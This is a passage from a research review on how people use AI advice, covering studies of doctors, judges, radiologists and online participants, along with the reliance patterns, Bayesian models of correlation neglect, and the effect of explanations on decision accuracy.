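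The scale may explain part of this pattern. A confident verdict is near one end, so a participant who is unsure and answers near the middle appears to disagree strongly. But this should affect both kinds of verdict, and the size of the disagreement grew with confidence only for accusations. Participants also had no good reason to give confident verdicts more weight, because the experimenters assigned the confidence levels at random. A real model's confidence would usually carry some information about whether it was right.

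Participants also overrated themselves. Decades of research, summarised by Loconte and colleagues, have found that laypeople detect lies no better than chance. Yet on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better), participants with the 89% accurate model gave an average rating of 5.95, slightly in their own favour. People who thought more highly of their own ability departed further from the model's verdicts.

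The experiment shows how much of the model's accuracy was lost, but not how much the accurate model helped, because there was no group without a model. The loss was larger in an earlier experiment, published in 2021 by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere and described by Loconte and colleagues. A real lie-detection model was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule the model or adjust its verdicts within limits.

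### Doctors and language models

In the best-known medical study of this kind, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4. Raters who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning and the diagnoses. Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

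The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help doctors, though many people took the result that way. Its confidence interval for the benefit runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. The model alone outscored physicians with conventional resources, but that margin was also uncertain, at between 2 and 30 points. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

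The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model is from 2023 and later trials have found clearer benefits. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients rather than diagnosing them. Even GPT-4's help raised their scores by 6.5 points, but they took about two minutes longer over each case.

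*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues, was a direct response to Goh's result. It used a customised GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and commented on their disagreements. Doctors scored 85% and 82% in the two versions of this setup, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%.

The most informative recent trial is about kidney disease. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 participants, three-quarters of them nephrologists and most of them in France. Participants read complex written cases and listed up to three possible diagnoses. Those without AI included the correct diagnosis 37.2% of the time, while those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 included it 57.5% of the time. GPT-5 alone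 included it 77.1% of the time.

Participants with AI gave an answer before they saw GPT-5's suggestion, so the trial shows where the model's accuracy was lost. In the 178 instances where a participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, participants corrected 85 answers and left 93 wrong. Only one of the 69 answers that had been right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The shortfall therefore came overwhelmingly from under-reliance, with doctors rejecting correct suggestions.

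In the mammogram experiment described earlier, by contrast, false suggestions caused radiologists to make many errors. Those radiologists rated one image after another with the suggestion already in view, and the experimenters had deliberately made many of the suggestions wrong. Neither study shows that doctors in general trust AI too much or too little.

In the nephrology trial, participants in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time before they saw the suggestion, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. Perhaps they put less effort into an answer that they knew they could revise. Comparing the same doctors before and after the suggestion would therefore have overstated the benefit of the AI, showing a gain of 32 points instead of the 20 points found by comparing the groups.

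Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, had 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnose 40 written cases of rare bone and joint diseases, then diagnose the same cases again later that day with a model's suggestions. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among physicians of intermediate rank and from 59% to 83% among senior physicians. The model alone diagnosed 90% of the cases correctly. Some of the gain may have come from looking at each case twice, since no group reconsidered the cases without AI.

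To make these results comparable, the table shows the percentage of the gap between unassisted doctors and the model that assistance closed. A value of 0% means the doctors gained nothing, and 100% means they matched the model.

| Study | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
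| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| Li and colleagues, intermediate rank | 42.2% | 68.8% | 90% | 56% |
| Li and colleagues, senior rank | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% | 79% |

In most of the later studies the share is between a half and four-fifths, so the 2024 trial's result now looks unusually poor. But the shares are not strictly comparable, because the scores measure different things. Also, doctors without the model could consult other references in the first two trials but not in the nephrology trial or the orthopaedic study, which made it easier to show a benefit from the model in the last two.

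Meta-analyses of physicians assisted by language models find a smaller average benefit than these examples suggest. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an effect size (g) of 0.20 compared with unassisted physicians. An update through June 2026 covered 42 studies and found a g of 0.22, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). At that size, the average assisted physician would do better than about 59% of unassisted ones. The benefit hardly changed between the two analyses, although models improved a great deal over the period. Doctors may not be making use of the improvement, or many of the newer studies may have tested older models.

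These figures compare assisted physicians only with unassisted ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also looked at studies that tested the model alone, and found that assisted clinicians did not always do better than the model. They found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025, but could pool only two for diagnostic accuracy. The resulting estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

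All of the trials in the table used written cases, which may overstate the model's accuracy because someone has already selected the relevant facts. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies that found language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. If the model's advantage is smaller in practice, doctors lose less accuracy by overriding it.

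### Judges and risk scores

Courts offer evidence from real decisions by experienced people who have information about a case that the algorithm lacks. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). In the early 2000s, the state began giving judges scores that predicted whether certain people convicted of felonies would reoffend. Judges could disregard the scores.

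The risk scores led judges to give higher-scoring defendants longer sentences than before and lower-scoring defendants shorter ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Part of the explanation is how judges treated young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises the risk score. Judges nevertheless tended to be lenient with them, in keeping with a long tradition of regarding the young as less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old with a high score a short sentence may accept the prediction and still think a long sentence would be unjust. An analyst who looked only at reoffending would count this as under-reliance. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may therefore have overestimated judges' prediction errors. The problem is less serious for the New York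 bail decisions discussed above, because the law there required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, also examines bail decisions, in a setting where judges received an algorithm's recommendation on each defendant and could override it. The selective-labels problem arises here too, but cases went to judges more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues could use the differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes. They could then test whether each judge's overrides led to less misconduct than following the algorithm would have, with the same number of people released.

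About 90% of the judges did not outperform the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% made decisions that were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm's when they overrode it.

An average across all the judges would have hidden this minority. Angelova and colleagues offer what they call only suggestive evidence about what set these judges apart. The successful judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, as a person should in a broken-leg case. The others were more likely to overreact to highly salient events.

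## When can a less accurate person still improve on the model?

A person who is right less often than a model can still improve on it by overriding it mostly when it is wrong. A minority of the bail judges did this. Whether people can do it depends on what they know that the model doesn't, and on how they use its advice.

### Counting overrides

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts decisions into eight "reliance patterns", based on whether the person's first judgment, the model's answer and the final decision were each right (1) or wrong (0).

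| Pattern | Person at first | Model | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance |
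| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance |

Some of the terms are confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means that a person replaced a wrong answer with the model's right one, which most people would call taking good advice.

Suppose the model is more accurate than the person, and the person never changes an answer they both gave. Campagner and colleagues prove that synergy then occurs exactly when human correction holds, meaning that the model is wrong more often than right when the person overrides it.

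We can see why by counting cases. In patterns 000, 011, 100 and 111, the final decision is right when the model is right and wrong when the model is wrong, so these cases can't put the assisted person ahead of the model or behind it. The assisted person gains on the model in patterns 101 and 001, and loses ground in patterns 010 and 110. If $n_{101}$ is the number of cases with pattern 101, and so on, then

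$$\text{final decisions right} - \text{model's answers right} = (n_{101} - n_{010}) + (n_{001} - n_{110})$$

The second bracket covers cases where the person initially agreed with the model and then changed the answer. If this never happens, the bracket is zero, and the assisted person beats the model exactly when right overrides ($n_{101}$) outnumber wrong ones ($n_{010}$). Since the model is more accurate than the unassisted person, beating the model is enough for synergy.

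The person's overall accuracy doesn't appear in this formula. In principle, a doctor who is right 76% of the time could improve on a model that is right 95% of the time. But the better the model, the more selective the doctor has to be about overriding it. This model gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so in a yes-or-no task, overrides do more good than harm only if the doctor is more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

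In Lai and Tan's fake-review experiment, this ratio had to be above 6.7. Participants who saw the accuracy statement managed only 1.6.

### Radiologists and knee scans

In one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues re-analysed, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans. Each radiologist gave a first judgment, saw a model's answer and then made a final decision. Across 1,548 decisions, the radiologists' first judgment was right in 1,181 (76%), the model in 1,242 (80%) and the final decision in 1,196 (77%). The advice helped a little, but the radiologists would have been right more often if they had always accepted the model's answer.

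The radiologists were right in 202 of their overrides and wrong in 238, a net loss of 36 correct decisions. In another 12 cases, a radiologist changed an answer that matched the model's, which made the answer worse 11 times and better once, a net loss of 10. Together, these losses explain why the radiologists made 46 fewer correct decisions than the model.

If the radiologists had accepted the model's correct advice in 47 more of those 238 cases, they would have made 1,243 right decisions, one more than the model, and achieved synergy. Accepting it in 37 more cases instead of 47 would have been enough for human correction, with 202 right overrides and 201 wrong ones. But they would still have made fewer right decisions than the model, because of the 12 cases in which they departed from an answer they had shared with it.

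Forty-seven is only a fifth of the wrong overrides, but the radiologists could not have reached synergy just by trusting the model more, because they would have accepted more bad advice along with the good. If they had copied every answer, they would have got 1,242 right, the same as the model. They had to tell good advice from bad, and they could barely do so. When they disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer 91% of the time if it was right and 84% of the time if it was wrong.

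### The pattern across seven studies

Campagner and colleagues made the same counts for seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a first judgment before seeing the model's answer.

| Study | People alone | Model alone | Final decision | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | No |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | No |
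| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | No |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | No |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 | Yes |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 | Yes |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 | Yes |

There was synergy in all three studies where people were more accurate than the model, but in none of the four where the model was more accurate. In those four, wrong overrides outnumbered right ones. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same split between experiments where people were more accurate and those where the model was. Two of the results were close, though. In the study of small-bowel inflammation, 22 more correct decisions out of 4,480 would have produced synergy, and in the X-ray study people were ahead of the model by only three decisions out of 288.

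Campagner and colleagues call the failure in the first four studies a dominance trap. They suggest that when a model is much stronger than the people it advises, those people may stop correcting its remaining errors.

However, their own counts suggest that clinicians in the four studies without synergy were hurt by rejecting the model's good advice, not by giving way to it. When these clinicians disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer between 68% and 87% of the time. When they had been right and the model wrong, they kept the right answer at least 84% of the time, compared with only 64% in the colorectal study, where there was synergy. But when they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer in only 16% to 41% of cases, compared with 81% in the X-ray study and 77% in the colorectal study. Rejecting the model's advice does more harm when the model is more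 accurate than the clinicians, because it is then right in most disagreements.

The doctors in the colitis study also had a low switching rate, 34%, and still achieved synergy. Campagner and colleagues express a common test of appropriate reliance as two conditions: people accept correct advice more often than they reject it, and they reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. The doctors would fail this test because they met only the second condition.

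A person can also pass the test and still be less accurate than the model. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on 120 patients, and the model is right about 90 of them. The doctor accepts 60 of the 90 correct suggestions and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones. The doctor has then made 30 wrong overrides and 20 right ones, and is right about ten fewer patients than the model, despite seeming to use its advice sensibly.

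These data are limited because researchers simulated the model in five of the seven studies, including all four in which it was more accurate than the clinicians. Those studies show how clinicians respond to advice that the researchers designed, and a real model's errors might be easier or harder to spot. Some of the reported sample sizes also don't match the numbers of clinicians and cases. For example, 12 radiologists reading 120 scans each would make 1,440 decisions, not the reported 1,548.

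Some of the gains may not come from the model's advice. In the colitis study, doctors made 70 more right decisions after seeing the model's answers than before. More than half of this gain came from cases where the doctor and the model had initially agreed. In those cases, doctors abandoned a wrong answer 52 times and a right one 15 times. A second look at the video could have had the same effect without a model.

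Finally, we can measure human correction only after learning the right answers. Ferrario and colleagues make this point about synergy, noting that a doctor can't tell from a good record whether to override the model on the patient in front of her. She needs some reason to think that this case is one of the exceptions.

### Different information and different mistakes

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) describe two reasons a less accurate person can still improve on the model. The person may have information that the model lacks, or may process the same information differently and so make different mistakes. The researchers tested each reason in an experiment where people on their own were less accurate than the model, and in both experiments people improved on it.

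In the first, online participants estimated the prices of 15 American houses. The model knew each house's address, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. One group of participants had the same facts, and the other also saw a photograph of the house. Everyone gave an estimate, saw the model's estimate and then gave a final one.

| | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
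| Average error without the photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
| Average error with the photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |

People who had the photograph were still much less accurate than the model when they worked alone, but they reduced its error by 9%. Without the photograph, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The counting argument doesn't apply directly here, because a price between two estimates can be closer to the truth than either. Still, people clearly improved on the model only when they had information that it lacked.

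The second experiment used distorted pictures of things such as dogs and aeroplanes. People working alone mislabelled about 30% of the pictures. Hemmer and colleagues gave participants advice from one of two models, each of which mislabelled 26.7%. One was an ordinary image classifier, and the other was trained on people's labels as well as the correct ones so that it would concentrate on pictures people found hard.

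People's error fell to 24.7% with the ordinary model and to 14.6% with the other model, although the other model was no more accurate on the test pictures. The results differed because the models got different pictures wrong. People working alone were right on only about a quarter of the pictures that the ordinary model got wrong, but on 93% of those that the other model got wrong. When they used the other model, they corrected most of its mistakes.

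The test used only 15 pictures, which Hemmer and colleagues chose so that the two models would be equally accurate. This favoured the model that had learned from people's labels, which was wrong on 33.8% of the full set of test pictures, against 26.7% for the ordinary model. A model that makes different mistakes from people may therefore make more mistakes overall, and an organisation would have to be confident that people will catch them.

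### What advice adds to what a person knows

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Saurabh Amin and colleagues, starts from the value of information. They define this as the amount by which the best possible use of the information would reduce a person's average error. If the person already has information $H$, the value of the model's signal $A$ is the extra reduction it allows:

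$$v(A \mid H) = v(A, H) - v(H)$$

The value a model adds to an expert's judgment can be very different from its value on its own. A model that detects exactly the same features in an X-ray as an expert may be highly accurate and still give the expert no new information.

Agreement between a doctor and a model can justify treatment when a diagnosis from only one of them would not. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag it, and their mistakes are independent, the chance is 83%.

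People seldom make the best possible use of advice. The actual benefit is therefore smaller:

$$\text{error alone} - \text{error with the model} = v(A \mid H) - \text{behavioural penalty}$$

For numerical estimates scored by squared error, the behavioural penalty is the average squared distance between the person's decision and the best decision that the same information allowed. If the penalty is larger than the value of the signal, advice makes the person's decisions worse, even when the signal is informative.

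Amin and colleagues focus on a penalty that arises when the person and the model rely on the same evidence. They treat the evidence about a case as a pool of small cues, of which the person and the model each have some. Information overlap, written $\lambda$, is the share of the model's cues that the person already has. Correlation neglect means treating shared evidence as independent. For example, a doctor neglects correlation if she notices a shadow on a scan, sees that the model has flagged the patient because of that shadow, and counts the flag as additional evidence.

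### Three regimes as the model improves

The theory becomes precise if we measure the strength of evidence by its precision, which is the inverse of its variance. Let $\tau_0$ be the strength of what everyone knows beforehand, $\tau_H$ the strength of the person's evidence and $\tau_A$ the strength of the model's. The person's average squared error alone is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$, and the model's is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$. If $S$ is the sum of all three strengths, a person who combines the two sources as if they were independent has an error of

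$$\frac{1}{S}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{S}\right)$$

The error would be $1/S$ if the evidence were independent. Overlap multiplies this error by the factor in brackets, which equals 1 when $\lambda$ is zero.

Suppose that the person already has 60% of the model's cues, and that $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are both 1. The person's error alone is then 0.500. As the model gets stronger, the best arrangement changes:

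| Strength of the model's evidence | Error of the model alone | Error of an assisted person who neglects overlap | Error of an assisted person who allows for overlap | Regime under neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 | Impairment |
| 1.1 | 0.476 | 0.460 | 0.436 | Synergy |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 | Automation |

Below a strength of 0.4, the model adds so little that double-counting outweighs the benefit, and the person does best alone (impairment). Between 0.4 and about 1.2, the assisted person does better than either the person or the model alone. Above about 1.2, the model alone does best, which Amin and colleagues call the automation regime.

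In this example, a less accurate person can improve on the model only while the model is between 1 and 1.2 times as strong as the person. With less overlap, the range is much wider. If the person already had only 20% of the model's cues, there would be no impairment at any strength, and the person could improve on a model up to 3.1 times as strong. If the overlap were above 75%, there would be no synergy, and the best choice would switch from person to model as soon as the model became stronger.

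Automation eventually does better than a person advised by the model, because the person doesn't get better at using the advice as the model improves. A very strong model already has most of the person's evidence, but the person keeps counting the shared part twice. Someone who allowed for the overlap would give their own evidence less and less weight as the model improved, and would never do worse than the model. But the gain could be too small to be worth the person's time. In the last row of the table, perfect use of the advice reduces the error only from 0.400 to 0.397.

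### Radiologists and chest X-rays

The best evidence that professionals neglect correlation comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimate the probability of abnormalities. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history (such as symptoms and laboratory results), or both. The AI used only the X-ray.

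Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. "Accuracy" here means agreement with experts, as it does in an emulating task. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It had an AUC of 0.85, but a statistically optimal combination of the AI's probability with a radiologist's estimate would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates did contain useful information that the AI's lacked.

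When participants saw the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average became no more accurate. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's advice helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when the AI gave a probability in the middle of the range. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but it harmed the judgments of those who had been confident that there was no abnormality, and who had been right more often than not.

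Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm. A radiologist who moves only part of the way towards the best estimate still moves in the right direction, so if underweighting is the only mistake, any decision that changes because of the advice changes for the better. Correlation neglect, however, can push the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality and the AI gives a probability of 30%. Taken alone, this is evidence for the abnormality because it is above 10%. But suppose the radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow and put the probability at 40%. If the AI's 30% is based on the same shadow, it may be a reason to lower the estimate, but a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence will raise it.

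When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although the best use of the AI's evidence and their own would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues compared three statistical models of how radiologists combined the evidence. The model in which radiologists treated the two sources as independent fitted best by a wide margin. In that model, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 is full weight. They therefore gave the AI too little weight and also wrongly treated its evidence as independent of their own.

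Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it depends on inferring what radiologists saw in an X-ray from the probabilities they reported. The harm from uncertain advice appears directly in the experimental comparison, so it doesn't depend on that inference. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone.

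People underweight the AI's advice in other settings too. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports this in an experiment where the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the Bayesian framework, found it among online workers answering multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, and workers using it were right 85.1% of the time.

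Unlike Kong and colleagues, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* found that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Kong and colleagues kept only cases in which the model they tested gave a definite answer, which may have raised its score and could explain some of the difference.

Their results give less support to correlation neglect. They could reject the idea that workers completely ignored overlap in evidence, but couldn't tell how well workers allowed for it. There was little overlap to ignore, because workers already had only an estimated 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's. Two people reading the same X-ray probably share much more of their evidence.

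### Does automation always win in the end?

The prediction that automation will eventually outperform people assisted by AI depends on several assumptions. The main one, which Amin and colleagues state explicitly, is that people don't get better at using advice. If radiologists learned to recognise when the AI was reacting to something they had already seen, this would happen later, and if they used the advice perfectly, it would never happen.

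The prediction also requires some overlap. Without it, correlation neglect does no harm, and the assisted person always does better than the model. But Kong and colleagues show that too little trust in the model can make the assisted person do worse than the model even without overlap. In their theory, if people give the model's evidence less than half the weight it deserves, a strong enough model will outperform the people it assists. At the weight they estimated for the online workers, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would, even with the model's help, be less accurate than any model that is right more than about 90% of the time.

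Another assumption is that the model can keep improving until it crosses the threshold, but it may run out of cues first. In the example with 20% overlap, the model alone becomes more accurate than the assisted person once it is 3.1 times as strong as the person. Suppose that half of the person's evidence comes from things the model can't observe, such as how a patient walks into the room, and that the model would be only 2.5 times as strong as the person even if it used every cue it can observe. At its best, the model alone would then have an error of 0.286, against 0.272 for the assisted person, so the person would still improve on a much stronger model despite neglecting the overlap. A new sensor or access to more records could change this by giving the model some of the person's private evidence.

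Overlap might also change as models improve. Amin and colleagues argue that it should stay roughly constant, but they assume that a model draws more cues at random from the same pool, and so picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in steady proportions. Real models don't learn at random. Kong and colleagues found that two models had different overlaps with the same group of workers, and that overlap was about 20% in mathematics but close to zero in moral reasoning. Developers can also deliberately reduce overlap by training a model on what people tend to miss.

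The theory also assumes that people know how reliable they and the model are, which the lie-detection participants clearly didn't. Someone who underrates the model will start doing worse than it sooner than the theory predicts. But when the model is weak and its output mostly duplicates what the person already knows, underrating it helps them avoid counting the same information twice.

Perhaps the most important simplification is the assumption that the person's evidence is equally strong in every case. In a broken-leg case, that evidence is decisive. Someone who overrode the model only in such cases would improve on it, however accurate the model was. The online workers showed a modest version of this ability with the weaker model, Llama. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the model's, based on the worker's stated confidence and the model's record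 on each question. With GPT-4o, the rule would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points, mostly by following the model more often. With Llama, it did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning.

A less accurate person has less room to improve on the model as the model gets better. If the model is right in 99% of cases, even flawless overrides can raise accuracy by only one percentage point. In a yes-or-no task, the person would have to be more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to raise accuracy at all.

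## Do explanations improve decisions when the model is more accurate?

When a model is more accurate than the people it advises, they often make better decisions if they also see an explanation. Most of this gain seems to come from people agreeing with the model more often. There is much less evidence that explanations help people notice when the model is wrong, though that is the usual reason for providing them.

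To see how agreement alone can raise accuracy, suppose that a person follows the model on a random share $s$ of cases and decides the rest alone. If the model's accuracy is $m$ and the person's is $h$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,m + (1-s)\,h$$

Suppose a person is right 55% of the time and the model 85%. If they follow the model on half of the cases, they will be right 70% of the time. If an explanation makes them follow the model on 80% of cases, their accuracy rises to 79%. They gain nine points without getting any better at telling which of the model's answers are wrong, and a meaningless explanation could have had the same effect.

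Now suppose the person is right 75% of the time and the model 65%. If the explanation again leads the person to follow 80% of the model's answers instead of half, accuracy falls from 70% to 67%.

This agreement confound affects any experiment in which the model is more accurate than the participants. The improvement in decisions is real, and a hospital that has to leave decisions with doctors may benefit from it. But the hospital might get as much improvement by telling doctors to trust the model more, and the extra trust would make decisions worse if the model were later used on patients for whom it was less accurate than the doctors.

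Overall accuracy can't show whether an explanation helps people judge the model's answers or only persuades people to follow them, so researchers also need to report how often people followed the model's right answers and how often they followed its wrong ones. An explanation that improves judgment should widen the gap between these two rates, while one that only persuades should raise both together.

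### Shaded words in hotel reviews

The classic example is Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews. The model was right 87% of the time, and each group of participants received a different kind of help.

| What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | – | – |
| Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 54.4% | – | – |
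| Shaded words | 57.6% | – | – |
| Model's answer | 61.9% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Model's answer and randomly shaded words | 69.3% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Model's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Model's answer and shaded words | 72.5% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Model's answer and a statement of its accuracy | 74.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |

Explanations without the model's answer helped only slightly. Lai and Tan suspect that even the small gain from shaded words came from the practice reviews at the start. One was a fake review with the word "my" shaded many times, and a participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards.

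Showing the model's answer helped more, and adding shaded words to it worked about as well as adding a statement of the model's accuracy. But the shading didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. With it, they followed the model 14.3 percentage points more often when it was right and 14.1 points more often when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 10.6 points only because the model was right much more often than it was wrong. If it had been right half the time, the same changes would have left their accuracy almost unchanged.

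Shading words at random produced 7.4 of those 10.6 points. Lai and Tan think that participants also got something useful from the real shading, since they followed the model more often with it than with the random kind. However, the real shading raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.2 points over random shading, and of right answers by only 4.9. It may simply have been more convincing. (The model made few mistakes, so the rates for wrong answers are imprecise.)

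Lai and Tan also varied the accuracy they stated for the model, sometimes giving a false figure. When they told participants that the model was about 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, participants followed 74.5% of its answers, compared with 64.4% when they saw no statement at all. Their accuracy rose from 61.9% to 70.1%. Anyone who took the statement seriously would have had no reason to follow the model, so this gain can't have come from understanding. Agreement with the model fell to 66.8% when participants were also told that it was correct "5 out of 10 times".

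Other early experiments had the same weakness. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, lists several in which explanations improved people's performance but the model alone did better. In one, people guessing someone's income bracket were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with help, while the model was right 75% of the time. In another, people's estimates of house prices were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with help, compared with $200,000 for the model. In *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, Lai, Carton and Tan (2020) knew of no experiment in which accuracy rose significantly and the gain couldn't be due to people trusting a superior model more.

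### When people and the model are equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues removed the confound by choosing questions on which the model was about as accurate as the participants. This makes $h$ and $m$ equal in the formula above, so following more of the model's answers at random doesn't change accuracy. An explanation can raise accuracy only by helping people choose which answers to follow.

The participants were online workers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Every assisted group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. Participants judging reviews earned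 an extra bonus only if they were right more than 90% of the time, so they couldn't get it by copying the model.

Assistance produced synergy on all three tasks, but adding explanations made no significant difference. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted phrases. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer tended to help when the answer was right and do harm when it was wrong. The quality of the explanations doesn't seem to account for this, since participants did no better when a researcher chose the highlighted phrases by hand.

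Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the opposite answer whenever the model was unsure. As intended, participants then agreed less with the model's uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy didn't improve because they rejected too many right answers along with the wrong ones.

Book reviews were a partial exception. On the reviews that the model got wrong, participants' accuracy was about 5% higher when they saw an explanation than when they saw only the model's confidence. Most people got these reviews right without help, so perhaps the mistakes were obvious enough for participants to learn to be wary of the model.

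Later studies have mostly found similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people given explained advice did better than people with no help by 0.59 standard deviations. They did better than people given the same kind of advice without an explanation by only 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so a modest benefit is still possible. The analysis drew on just nine articles and counted confidence scores as explanations, which blurs the comparison a little. The much larger 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect of explanations, according to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*.

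*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an explanation from that of the model's answer by showing them one after the other. The study gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. Participants chose an answer alone, could change it after seeing the model's answer, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the model's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

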